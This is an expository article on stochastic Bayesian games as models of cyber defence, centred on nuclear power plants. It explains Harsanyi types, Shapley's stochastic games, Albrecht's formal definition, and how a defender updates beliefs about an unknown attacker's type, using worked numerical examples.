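# Stochastic Bayesian games in security: modelling attackers whose type and strategy are unknown

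## Hidden opponents and changing states: the two models behind the framework

A stochastic Bayesian game (SBG) is a mathematical model of a contest that runs over time, in which at least one side does not know what kind of opponent it faces. Security researchers use it to work out how to defend a computer network or an industrial plant when the intruder might be a foreign spy or an angry employee, and when each successful break-in changes what the intruder can do next. The model combines two older ones. Bayesian games, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, deal with the unknown opponent. Stochastic games, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deal with the changing situation. Maccarone (2021), in *Stochastic Bayesian Games for the Cybersecurity of Nuclear Power Plants*, uses the Bayesian part to represent a plant defender's uncertainty about the attacker's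 characteristics and the stochastic part to represent uncertainty about how their encounter turns out.

### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Both models belong to game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a game, each player has a set of actions. Once everyone has acted, each player receives a payoff, a number that measures how good the result is for that player. A strategy is a player's complete plan for choosing actions. It may name a single action, or it may be mixed and assign probabilities to several, as when a guard varies the patrol route at random.

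A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others are doing. When every player's strategy is a best response to all the rest, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium. Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, treats this result as the foundation of modern game theory.

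*Stochastic Bayesian Games for the Cybersecurity of Critical Infrastructures* (Maccarone and Cole, 2021) illustrates these ideas with a small example. A defender chooses between two defences and an attacker between two attacks. The attacker is either a disgruntled employee or a terrorist. In each cell below, the defender's payoff comes first and the attacker's second.

| | Employee, attack 1 | Employee, attack 2 | Terrorist, attack 1 | Terrorist, attack 2 |
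|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 0, 2 | −10, 1 | 0, −1 | −10, 10 |
| Defence 2 | −3, 10 | 0, 2 | −3, 3 | 0, 4 |

Suppose the defender knows the attacker is the employee. Attack 1 gives the employee a higher payoff than attack 2 whichever defence is in place (2 rather than 1 under one defence, 10 rather than 2 under the other), which makes it the employee's dominant action. The defender can therefore expect attack 1 and choose defence 1, which loses nothing. If the attacker is known to be the terrorist, attack 2 is dominant (10 rather than −1, or 4 rather than 3), and defence 2 stops it at no loss.

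So each defence is right for one attacker and wrong for the other. The defender loses 10 by using defence 1 against the terrorist, but only 3 by using defence 2 against the employee. The defender's payoffs are the same in both halves of the table, so the attacker's type matters to this defender only because it predicts which attack will come.

### Incomplete information and Harsanyi's types

A defender who cannot tell which half of the table applies has incomplete information. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) uses the term for players who lack full knowledge of the rules of the game, including what the others want and what they can do. A player with imperfect information knows the rules but has not seen everything that has happened so far. For example, an operator might know exactly what an intruder is after, but not whether the intruder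 has already reached the control network. An operator who can watch every keystroke but cannot tell whether the person typing is a thief or a saboteur has incomplete information. Real defenders usually have both problems.

A player who does not fully know the rules of a game may not know what physical result a set of actions will produce, how much the other players value that result, or which actions they have available. Harsanyi showed that all three kinds of ignorance can be treated as ignorance about payoffs. Only the case of available actions needs explaining. If an attacker lacks the malware needed to command a pump controller, the modeller can leave that attack on the list and give it a hugely negative payoff for that attacker, who will then never choose it.

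The harder obstacle was an infinite regress of beliefs. The defender's best action depends on what the defender thinks the attacker wants, the attacker's best action depends on what the attacker thinks the defender thinks about that, and so on. If beliefs are probabilities, the analyst needs probabilities over payoffs, then probabilities over those probabilities, at every level and for every player. Harsanyi accepted that mathematicians could define such a hierarchy properly, but thought any model built on it would be too cumbersome to use.

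Harsanyi solved this problem by adding a lottery at the start of the game. Before anyone acts, chance (which game theorists call "nature") draws a type for each player. A player's type includes everything private about them that matters to the game: their payoffs, their resources, and what they know or believe about the other players. Each player learns only their own type, but they all know the type distribution, which gives the probabilities that govern the draw. The players therefore know the rules in full and lack only the other players' types, which have already been drawn. This turned a game of incomplete information into one of complete but imperfect information, which existing theory could handle.

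The lottery need not be a real event. Harsanyi offered a second reading in which the players are drawn at random from large populations of possible players. A plant's operators, for example, might think of their next intruder as a random draw from everyone who might want to attack the plant.

A single distribution can stand in for an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. Gul explains how with two gamblers and a die. After the roll, someone tells the first gambler whether the number is odd or even, and tells the second whether it is prime (2, 3 or 5). Each gambler knows what kind of hint the other received. Suppose the die shows 2. The first gambler hears "even", gives 2, 4 and 6 a chance of one third each, and so puts the chance of a high number (4 or more) at two thirds. The first gambler can also work out what the second may believe. There is a one-third chance that the second heard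 "prime" and puts the chance of a high number at one third, and a two-thirds chance that the second heard "not prime" and puts it at two thirds. Further beliefs about beliefs follow by the same arithmetic, so nobody has to specify them separately. They all come from the six equally likely faces of the die and the rule for giving hints.

Harsanyi's model relies on what game theorists call a common prior, meaning that all players start from the same type distribution and each knows that the others do. The gamblers can reasonably assume this about a die, but it is a much stronger assumption for a power plant and its potential attackers, since the operator is unlikely to publish its estimate of how many of them are terrorists. Harsanyi saw that players' beliefs might not fit any single distribution and extended the theory to such cases, but most of his paper and most later work keep the assumption.

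### Bayesian Nash equilibrium

With types in place, a strategy has to say what a player would do as each type that player might turn out to be. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of such strategies from which no type of any player gains by deviating, given its beliefs about the other players' types. In symbols, write $\theta_i$ for player $i$'s type, $\theta_{-i}$ for everyone else's, and $\sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})$ for the actions that the others' strategies prescribe. The action that player $i$'s strategy prescribes for type $\theta_i$ must then maximise

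$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}} P(\theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i)\; u_i\big(a_i,\, \sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i}),\, \theta_i,\, \theta_{-i}\big)$$

over all the actions $a_i$ open to that player. This is the player's average payoff $u_i$, weighted by how likely each combination of opposing types is. (If strategies are mixed, the average also runs over the randomised actions.) The condition is the ordinary Nash requirement applied to the game with the lottery at its start, which is how Harsanyi derived it.

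Maccarone and Cole give the employee a probability of 0.2 and the terrorist 0.8. Both types have a dominant action, so the employee plays attack 1 and the terrorist plays attack 2. The defender must choose one defence against this mix of types. Defence 1 has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × (−10) = −8, and defence 2 has an expected payoff of 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.6. The defender therefore chooses defence 2, and these three choices form the game's only equilibrium.

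The choice of defence 2 does not depend much on the exact estimate of 0.2. If $q$ is the probability that the attacker is the employee, defence 1 has an expected payoff of $-10(1-q)$ and defence 2 has an expected payoff of $-3q$. Defence 1 is better only when $q$ exceeds 10/13, or about 0.77, so defence 2 would still be the right choice if the true probability were three times the estimate. The threshold is this high because the two possible losses, 10 and 3, are so unequal. If they were about equal, the defender would have to switch at about one half.

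The same figures show the value of knowing the attacker's type. A defender who could identify the attacker beforehand would always pick the right defence and lose nothing, so at $q = 0.2$ this knowledge is worth 0.6. Its value is highest, about 2.3, at the switching point, where the defender is indifferent between the two defences and either may turn out badly.

The employee benefits from the defender's uncertainty. Against a defender who knew the attacker's type, the employee would get 2, but in the equilibrium the employee gets 10 because the defender guards against the terrorist instead. The terrorist gets 4 whether or not the defender knows the attacker's type. The terrorist would get 10 if the defender expected an employee, but a game with only one move gives the terrorist no chance to create that expectation.

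This example is unusually easy to solve because each attacker has a dominant action. Otherwise, each attacker's choice would depend on the defence they expected, and the defender's choice would depend on what the attackers were likely to do. The analyst would have to find strategies for all of them that were best responses to one another. The common prior would also start to matter, because attackers would need to know the defender's probabilities to predict the defence.

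### Stochastic games

An attack on a plant rarely takes just one move. Maccarone and Cole sketch it as a chain of three states: Normal, Hacked and Hazard. *Toward a game-theoretic metric for nuclear power plant security* (Maccarone, James and colleagues, 2020), an earlier conference talk, explained the states. In a Hacked state the intruder controls one or more of the computers that run the pumps and valves, or the network switch between them. In a Hazard state something physical has gone wrong, such as pump damage or the loss of a path for cooling water.

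Shapley (1953) gave the general form of such a contest in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. At every step the game is in some state, and each state has its own payoff table. The players see the state, then choose their actions at the same time. Their actions and the state determine the payoffs for that step and the transition probabilities, which are the chances of moving to each possible next state. The players then play again from the new state.

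Players in such a game have to weigh payoffs now against payoffs later. The usual method is to discount later payoffs, multiplying a payoff one step away by $\gamma$, a payoff two steps away by $\gamma^2$, and so on, with $\gamma$ below 1. Shapley got the same effect by giving the game some chance of ending at every step. If that chance is always 10 per cent, a payoff $t$ steps ahead arrives with probability $0.9^t$, which is the same as discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$. Either way, the total payoff stays finite even if the game has no fixed end.

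It helps to begin with only one player making decisions. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines the value of a state as the best total payoff, discounted and averaged over chance, that the player can expect from there onwards:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, u(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is the immediate payoff of action $a$ in state $s$, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. The equation breaks a long planning problem into single steps. At each step, the player needs only to compare actions by their immediate payoff plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

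An example with made-up numbers for the three-state chain shows what this adds. Suppose the defender loses 100 when the system reaches Hazard, which ends the game, and loses nothing for being in Normal or Hacked. At each step, an attacker who always behaves the same way moves the system from Normal to Hacked with probability 0.1, and from Hacked to Hazard with probability 0.5. A failed attempt leaves the state unchanged. Let $\gamma = 0.9$.

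If the defender does nothing, the value of the Hacked state solves $V = 0.9 \times (0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5V)$, which gives about −82. The value of the Normal state solves $V = 0.9 \times (0.1 \times (-82) + 0.9V)$, which gives about −39. A break-in therefore lowers the defender's value by about 43 points while every pump is still running.

Suppose the defender can use a firewall that halves the chance of a break-in and costs 1 per step of use. It is a waste if the defender considers only the current step, because no payoff in Normal depends on it. Over the whole game, however, it raises the value of Normal from about −39 to about −32, and would be worth buying at any price up to about 1.9 per step. A one-shot table like the one for the employee and the terrorist could reflect this only if someone had already worked out the future consequences and included them in the payoffs.

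The attacker in that calculation never reacts to the firewall. Shapley's players do react. He took the case of two players whose interests are directly opposed, so that one player's gain is always the other's loss (a zero-sum game), and replaced the "max" in the equation with the value of a payoff table, meaning the average payoff that the first player can guarantee however the opponent plays:

$$V(s) = \mathrm{val}\Big[\, u(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V(s') \Big]$$

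The table for state $s$ has one cell for each pair of actions, $a$ for the first player and $b$ for the second. Each cell holds the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of what comes next.

The values appear on both sides of the equation, but it has exactly one solution. Kalogiannis (2021) explains the proof in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*. Putting any guess at the values into the right-hand side produces a new guess. Each such step shrinks the distance between any two guesses to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeating it leads to the same solution from every starting guess. This is also a practical way to calculate the values. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds bring the error below one per cent of its initial size.

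Shapley also showed that both players have stationary optimal strategies, meaning strategies that depend only on the current state and not on how the game reached it. Security games are rarely strictly zero-sum. In the table above, for example, the employee can gain 10 while the defender loses 3. Fink later proved that an equilibrium in stationary strategies still exists for several players with partly opposed interests, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts. But such a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, in which case a state no longer has a single value that every player can calculate.

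### What each model leaves out

The Bayesian game of the employee and the terrorist includes neither time nor state. The defender chooses once, using fixed probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 for the two types. The game therefore cannot represent a partly compromised plant, or a defender who uses what the first move revealed to choose a second.

A stochastic game has time and states but no hidden types. Its players know each other's payoffs from the start, so they don't need past play to work out who they are facing and can use a stationary strategy, which depends only on the current state. A plant operator doesn't know an attacker's payoffs, so the attacker's past actions matter. Two intruders may both have brought the plant to the same Hacked state, one by a route an employee would take and the other by a route only a well-equipped outsider could manage. A defender who looks only at the current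 state will treat them alike.

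## The parts of a stochastic Bayesian game

*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2013) introduced the stochastic Bayesian game to help design robots and software agents that could deal with strangers, for instance in a nursing home or an online market, without any prior agreement about how anyone would behave. *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Albrecht, 2015) gives the full definition. It allows the players' interests to coincide or conflict, so security researchers could adopt it almost unchanged. For example, *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues, 2022) bases its model of network intrusions on it.

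### A running example

The definition has many symbols, and a small example makes them easier to follow. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

A plant is in one of two states, Normal or Hazard. It starts in Normal, and the game ends if it reaches Hazard. At each step the attacker either probes, exploring the network without touching any equipment, or strikes, trying to cause physical damage. At the same time, the defender either monitors the network while the plant runs as usual or isolates the network from the outside, which reduces production. The defender's payoffs and the risk from a strike are as follows.

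| | Payoff against a probe | Payoff against a strike | Chance that a strike causes Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Isolate | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A probe never causes Hazard. The attacker is one of two types and stays that type for the whole game. A cautious attacker strikes with probability 0.2 at every step, and an aggressive one with probability 0.6. The defender does not know which type is present and starts with a prior of 0.8 for cautious and 0.2 for aggressive.

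Against an attacker known to be cautious, monitoring earns an average of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 2 per step, and isolating earns 0.84. Against an aggressive attacker, monitoring earns 0 and isolating earns 0.52. So the better action for a single step depends on the type, as it did with the employee and the terrorist.

The risk of Hazard also depends on both the defender and the attacker. Under monitoring, it is 0.1 per step with a cautious attacker and 0.3 with an aggressive one, so the plant lasts about 10 steps on average in the first case and just over 3 in the second. Isolation cuts these risks to 0.02 and 0.06, which makes the plant last five times as long. No choice of actions removes the risk, so the defender can only delay Hazard and collect payoffs in the meantime.

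### The definition

Here is each part of a stochastic Bayesian game, with its counterpart in the example. The letter $i$ stands for any one player.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $S$, with $s^0$ and $\bar{S}$ | The finite set of states, the initial state and the terminal states | Normal and Hazard; play starts in Normal and ends in Hazard |
| $N$ | The players | Defender and attacker |
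| $A_i$ | The actions open to player $i$ | Monitor or isolate; probe or strike |
| $\Theta_i$ | The type space: every type that player $i$ could possibly have | For the attacker: cautious, aggressive and any other way of behaving |
| $u_i(s, a, \theta_i)$ | Player $i$'s payoff in state $s$ when the players choose the joint action $a$ and $i$ has type $\theta_i$ | 3 for the defender after monitor and probe |
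| $\pi_i(H^t, a_i, \theta_i)$ | Player $i$'s strategy: the probability of action $a_i$ after history $H^t$ for type $\theta_i$ | 0.2 for a strike by a cautious attacker |
| $T(s, a, s')$ | The probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after joint action $a$ | 0.5 for Normal to Hazard after monitor and strike |
| $\Upsilon(t, \theta)$ | The type distribution: the probability that the players have the types $\theta$ at time $t$ | 1 for the attacker's actual type, which the defender does not know |

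A joint action is a list with one action for each player. The history $H^t = \langle s^0, a^0, s^1, a^1, \ldots, s^t \rangle$ records every state and joint action up to the present. It contains no types or payoffs. If the defender could see the attacker's payoff at each step, it might be able to infer the attacker's type.

In a stochastic Bayesian game, the transition probabilities depend on the actions but not on the types. If an expert's strikes succeed more often than an amateur's, a modeller can't express this by giving the two attackers different types and the same action "strike". The model needs two actions, an expert strike and an amateur strike, and the amateur's strategy must give the expert strike a probability of zero.

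A payoff depends on the state in which the players act, not on the state they reach. The game ends when it reaches Hazard, so Hazard itself has no payoff. Its harm to the defender has to be represented through the payoffs for the actions that lead there or through the future payoffs the defender loses. The running example does both, since the defender loses 2 immediately from a strike under monitoring, and the strike may also end the game. Galinkin and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the payoff depend on the next state as well.

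A terminal state also means something different in a security setting. Albrecht says that the task is solved once the game reaches a terminal state, which suits a team of robots collecting objects. For a plant's operator, the terminal state may be an accident, so a guarantee that the game will terminate would be undesirable.

The model reduces to a Bayesian game if it has no states. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) point out in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that it reduces to a stochastic game if it has no types, though this game allows a wider range of strategies than Shapley's stationary ones.

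### One round of play

Each round runs as follows:

1. Chance draws a type for every player from the type distribution, and each player learns only their own.
2. Each player considers the history and picks an action, with the probabilities that their strategy gives for their type. Everyone moves at the same time.
3. Each player receives a payoff, which depends on the state, the joint action and their own type.
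4. Chance picks the next state according to the transition probabilities. If it is a terminal state, the game ends. Otherwise a new round begins.

Suppose that the defender always monitors. The attacker probes in the first round and the plant stays in Normal. In the second round the attacker strikes and the plant goes to Hazard. In the full technical report behind the 2013 paper, which has the same title, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) give the probability of any such course of play as a product over its rounds:

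$$\prod_{\tau} \Upsilon(\tau, \theta^\tau)\; T(s^\tau, a^\tau, s^{\tau+1}) \prod_{k \in N} \pi_k(H^\tau, a_k^\tau, \theta_k^\tau)$$

In each round, the probability of the types is multiplied by the probability of the actions given those types, and by the probability of the next state given those actions. The course of play just described has probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 with an aggressive attacker and 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08 with a cautious one. These differences between types allow a defender to learn from the history.

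### Types as programmes

The strategies in the running example ignore the past, but a strategy can depend on the entire history. For example, a patient attacker might probe until the defender has monitored three times in a row, and then strike. The plant is in Normal throughout, so a strategy that depends only on the current state could not produce this behaviour. A learning attacker might track how often the defender has monitored and strike more often as that frequency rises. Another might form beliefs about the defender and use them to plan its attack.

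Each of these attackers has a single type throughout, even though their behaviour changes. Albrecht therefore describes a type as a "programme" that governs a player's behaviour. The programme takes the history as input and returns a probability for each action. It can contain any rule, and the other players need not know how it works.

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's strategy can list several candidate strategies and treat each one as a type. The defender knows what an attacker of each type would do after any history, so the only unknown is which type is the right one. Uncertainty about strategies thus becomes uncertainty about types, and the defender can assign a probability to each type.

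Harsanyi's types also fixed both payoffs and strategies, but an analyst of a Bayesian game usually starts from the payoffs and derives the strategies by looking for an equilibrium. In a stochastic Bayesian game, the modeller can assign a strategy to a type directly. That strategy need not serve the type's payoffs well, so the list of types may include careless or misinformed attackers. Because the modeller can specify the strategy directly, the running example can also omit the attacker's payoffs. The defender needs to predict strikes, and the strike probabilities are enough for that. An analyst looking for an equilibrium would have to add the payoffs.

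The programme must put all its randomness into the probabilities it returns. For example, an attacker might secretly toss a weighted coin at each step. With probability 0.4, the coin tells it to choose between probing and striking with equal probability, and otherwise it probes. A strategy cannot depend on the coin, because the coin is not part of the history. But the attacker strikes with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so a programme that returns that probability describes the same behaviour. Albrecht states that the two descriptions are always equivalent when the players can see all states and actions.

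Because a type can be any programme, there are infinitely many possible types. Even attackers who ignore the past could strike with any probability between 0 and 1, and each probability is a different type. Albrecht therefore defines the type distribution over a finite set of true types, the ones that can occur in the game. The defender doesn't know this set and works with a finite list of guesses, called the hypothesised types. In the running example the list contains the true type, but a real defender can't be sure of that.

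### Fixed and changing types

Each round begins with a new draw of types, even when the intruder is one person with one plan. Whether the draw changes anything depends on the type distribution. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy call a type distribution static if its probabilities are the same at every time, and dynamic otherwise. They call it pure if, at every time, some combination of types has probability 1, and mixed otherwise. This table gives a security case for each of the four resulting classes.

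| | Pure | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Static | One intruder works in one way throughout. | Several gangs share a stolen password, and each is as likely to be the one acting at the last step as at the first. |
| Dynamic | A criminal who sells access to networks explores the plant's systems until a set date, then hands over to an extortion gang. | Several gangs share a stolen password, and amateurs take a growing share of the steps as it spreads. |

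Albrecht and colleagues later simplified the definition by removing time from the type distribution, which leaves only the static cases. They regard a pure distribution as the normal one, since it gives each player a single coherent behaviour.

The running example has a static, pure type distribution. The prior of 0.8 and 0.2 is the defender's belief about the attacker's type, not the type distribution itself. If it were the type distribution, the attacker's type would be redrawn at every step, and the attacker would strike with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28 regardless of what had happened before. The chance of a strike in both of the first two rounds, if the game lasted that long, would be 0.28², or about 0.08. With a fixed type it is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.6², or about 0.10, because an attacker who is aggressive in the first round is still aggressive in the second. Past strikes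 help the defender predict future ones only if the attacker's type persists in some way.

Harsanyi's lottery, which draws the types once before play begins, works in this second way. A modeller represents it here with a pure distribution and uses the prior to express the defender's uncertainty about which types were drawn.

Mixed distributions suit players who switch types for no visible reason. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types*, give defective machines and human beings as examples. In their experiments with people, they modelled each person as moving at random among a few simple types, though they could have used one complicated type containing them all. A modeller of attackers has the same choice. A single type can include the trigger for a change if the trigger is in the game's history, such as a failed strike.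 If the cause lies outside the game, such as a change of shift among the intruders, a mixed distribution may describe the change more easily.

The draw of new types can depend on the time but not on what the players have done. In the 2020 paper *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information*, a player's next type depends on that player's current type and on everyone's latest actions. That would fit an attacker whose aims shift after being caught, say from theft to revenge. In a stochastic Bayesian game, a programme can reproduce the change in such an attacker's behaviour, but the payoffs for a given type stay the same.

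Authors use the word "static" differently. Galinkin and colleagues call a type distribution static when each player keeps the same type throughout the game. In Albrecht's terms, such a distribution is both pure and static. *On the Equilibrium Elicitation of Markov Games Through Information Design*, a 2021 paper, also uses "static" for types that never change. Under Albrecht's definition, the type distribution for the gangs with the shared password can be static even though the attacker's type may change at every step.

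### What the players know

Albrecht assumes full observability, which means every player knows the whole history before choosing an action. In the running example, the defender sees every probe and every strike, and the attacker sees whether the defender has been monitoring or isolating. Neither knows the other's type or the other's choice in the current round.

The assumption that players can observe the state and past actions is hard to meet in a computer network, because intruders try to stay hidden and many can't see the defences. Albrecht warns that the results may not apply directly where the assumption fails, and Galinkin and colleagues drop it for that reason.

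Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also assume that the player they are designing knows everything about the game, including the states, the actions and the transition probabilities, except the other players' true types and the type distribution. The plant's defender therefore knows that a strike succeeds half the time under monitoring, but not how often the attacker will strike.

This treatment of the type distribution differs from Harsanyi's. If all the players knew this distribution, they would have a common prior, and Albrecht and Ramamoorthy show how to define a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for that case. They prefer not to use one, because an equilibrium assumes that the other players are rational and reason in a compatible way, which is hard to defend when their behaviour is unknown. Their alternative, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), specifies only how one player should respond to its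 own beliefs about the others.

### Types that contain beliefs

A type in a stochastic Bayesian game includes beliefs about the other players only if the modeller writes them into the programme. Other models of hidden opponents make those beliefs an explicit part of every type. Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi's *On Markov Games Played by Bayesian and Boundedly-Rational Players* describes a Bayesian Markov game ("Markov game" is another name for a stochastic game), in which each type consists of beliefs about which payoffs apply and about the other player's type. These beliefs stop at a finite depth, because experiments suggest that people think only a few steps into what others believe about them. Kets's *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* (2014) had already developed such types for games without changing states.

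Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain the idea with a robot and a person who gather food. The person may dislike robots and so gain 1 instead of 1.5 from food that the two load together, which gives two possible payoff tables, standard and robot-averse. One type of robot is sure that the standard table applies and that the person is either type 1 or type 3, but it cannot tell which. Both types of person are sure of the standard table, so the robot knows what the person thinks about the payoffs. However, a type 1 person thinks that the robot believes in the standard table, and a type 3 person thinks that it believes in the robot-averse one. The robot therefore has no belief about what the person thinks the robot believes, so its reasoning has a depth of one.

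The robot has no separate probabilities for type 1 and type 3 people, so it could not calculate its expected payoff if they behaved differently. Because of this limit, an equilibrium requires such types to behave alike, and some games have no equilibrium of this kind. Chandrasekaran and colleagues accept this as a consequence of limited reasoning.

As in a stochastic Bayesian game, the players see the state and one another's past actions. But their strategies depend only on the current state and their own type, so their type has to include whatever they learn. When one player acts, the other revises the beliefs that make up their type. The players don't need a common prior.

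Explicit beliefs make the game slow to solve. In *Bayesian Markov Games with Explicit Finite-Level Types*, Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi looked for an equilibrium in a game where two players share a communication channel and plan five steps ahead. The search took under two seconds with 16 types, 31 seconds with 36, and more than a day with 64. Merging types that behaved identically reduced the 64 to 25 and the time to about 53 minutes.

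Interactive POMDPs also remove the assumption of full observability. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes one decision maker who cannot see the state but receives noisy signals about it and keeps a probability for each possible state. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends this to several agents, each of which keeps probabilities over combinations of a physical state and a model of the other agent. That model may be a simple rule, such as choosing every action equally often, or a type in a fuller sense, which specifies the agent's beliefs, abilities and payoffs and assumes that the agent acts rationally on them.

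Their example has two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. An agent can open a door or listen for growls, which indicate the correct door 85 per cent of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger's position is reset at random for the next step, so what the agents heard before no longer helps them locate it. Neither agent sees what the other does. Each hears only creaks, which are 90 per cent accurate, and so has to judge whether the other has opened a door partly from what the other probably believes about the tiger. A defender who tries to infer an intruder's moves from unreliable alarms faces much the same problem.

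Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi keep the beliefs finite by building them in levels. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other agent's actions as noise. An agent at level 1 has beliefs about level 0 opponents, and so on. With $M$ models at each level, an agent at level $l$ has to solve on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that the agent may still fail to predict an opponent who reasons more deeply.

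| | Stochastic Bayesian game | Bayesian Markov game with finite-level types | Interactive POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a type contains | Payoffs and a strategy of any form | Beliefs about the payoffs and the other's type, to a fixed depth | Beliefs about the state and the other agent, plus abilities and payoffs |
| What players see | The state and all past actions | The state and all past actions | Noisy signals |
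| How a player's learning enters the model | Through a strategy that uses the history | Through changes in the type | Through changes in the type |

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy chose the simpler model because they considered interactive POMDPs infeasible to solve for most problems. In security work, a stochastic Bayesian game can still include an attacker who thinks about what the defender believes, but only if the defender has anticipated that attacker and worked out how they would act after every history.

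## How observed play changes beliefs about the attacker

Each attacker type the defender hypothesises gives a probability to every action after every history, so any observed action fits some types better than others. The defender can use these differences to calculate a posterior, which is the probability of each type given the history so far.

### From a history to a posterior

For each round, the defender looks up the probability that a type gave to the action the attacker took. The defender combines these probabilities into a single number, the likelihood $L(H^t \mid \theta_j)$, which measures how well type $\theta_j$ fits everything attacker $j$ has done. Bayes' rule then weights each likelihood by the type's prior $P_j(\theta_j)$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

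$$\Pr\nolimits_j(\theta_j \mid H^t) = \frac{L(H^t \mid \theta_j)\, P_j(\theta_j)}{\sum_{\hat\theta_j} L(H^t \mid \hat\theta_j)\, P_j(\hat\theta_j)}$$

Albrecht and colleagues study two ways of combining the probabilities. The product posterior multiplies them and the sum posterior adds them:

$$L_{\text{product}} = \prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi_j(H^\tau, a_j^\tau, \theta_j) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \pi_j(H^\tau, a_j^\tau, \theta_j)$$

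The standard method in Bayesian games is to multiply the probabilities that a type assigns to the attacker's observed actions, which suits an attacker who keeps one type throughout. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy introduced adding these probabilities instead, for opponents who change type. If the attacker takes an action that a type could never take, that type's product becomes zero permanently, but its sum only stays the same for that round.

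In the running example, suppose the defender monitors for three rounds and sees two strikes and then a probe, while the plant stays in Normal.

| | Prior | Strike | Strike | Probe | Product | Product × prior | Sum | Sum × prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.032 | 0.0256 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| Aggressive | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.144 | 0.0288 | 1.6 | 0.32 |

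The product posterior for the aggressive type is 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0256), or about 0.53. The sum posterior is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.96), or 0.25.

The calculation leaves out the plant's survival of two strikes. Under monitoring, a strike fails half the time whatever the attacker's type, so including the two failures would multiply both products by 0.25, and this factor would cancel out. Survival would be evidence about the attacker only if the types differed in skill, and the model represents skill through different actions.

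The product posterior is easiest to follow as odds, the ratio of one type's probability to the other's. Each strike triples the odds on the aggressive type, because that type strikes with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.2. Each probe halves the odds. They start at 1:4 and become 3:4, 9:4 and then 9:8, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2, 0.43, 0.69 and 0.53.

The sum posterior also rises to 0.43 after the first strike, but it stays there after the second because that strike doubles both sums. Strikes can never raise it above 0.43, and probes can never lower it below 0.11. It weighs the types by their average fit per round, so repeated evidence doesn't accumulate as it does in a product.

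The two posteriors also lead to different predictions. Before any play, the defender expects a strike with probability 0.28. After the three rounds, this probability rises to 0.41 with the product posterior and 0.30 with the sum posterior.

### An attacker whose type is fixed

The main guarantee for the product posterior comes from work on repeated games in which the state does not change. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) showed that if each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies that are compatible with the true ones, Bayesian updating eventually gives every player accurate predictions. Compatible roughly means that each player initially assigned some probability to anything that can really happen. If the players also know their own payoffs and maximise them given their beliefs, they end up playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated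 game.

A defender controls only one player and may face an attacker who is not rational, so the result about predictions matters more here than the one about equilibrium. Albrecht extends the prediction result to games with states by adding an extra player, "nature", whose actions are the state changes. Every player knows nature's next action, just as they know the current state in the original game, so they have nothing new to learn and the original theorem applies.

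The extended theorem has three main conditions. The attacker's type must stay fixed, the true type must be on the defender's list, and every type on the list must have a positive prior. Let $p$ be the true probability that the history so far continues in a particular way, and let $\hat p$ be the probability that the defender gives to the same continuation. Then for any tolerance $\epsilon > 0$ there is a time after which

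$$\left| \frac{p}{\hat p} - 1 \right| \le \epsilon$$

for every continuation that can really occur. The defender's forecasts of the whole future, not just the next round, come as close to the truth as anyone might ask.

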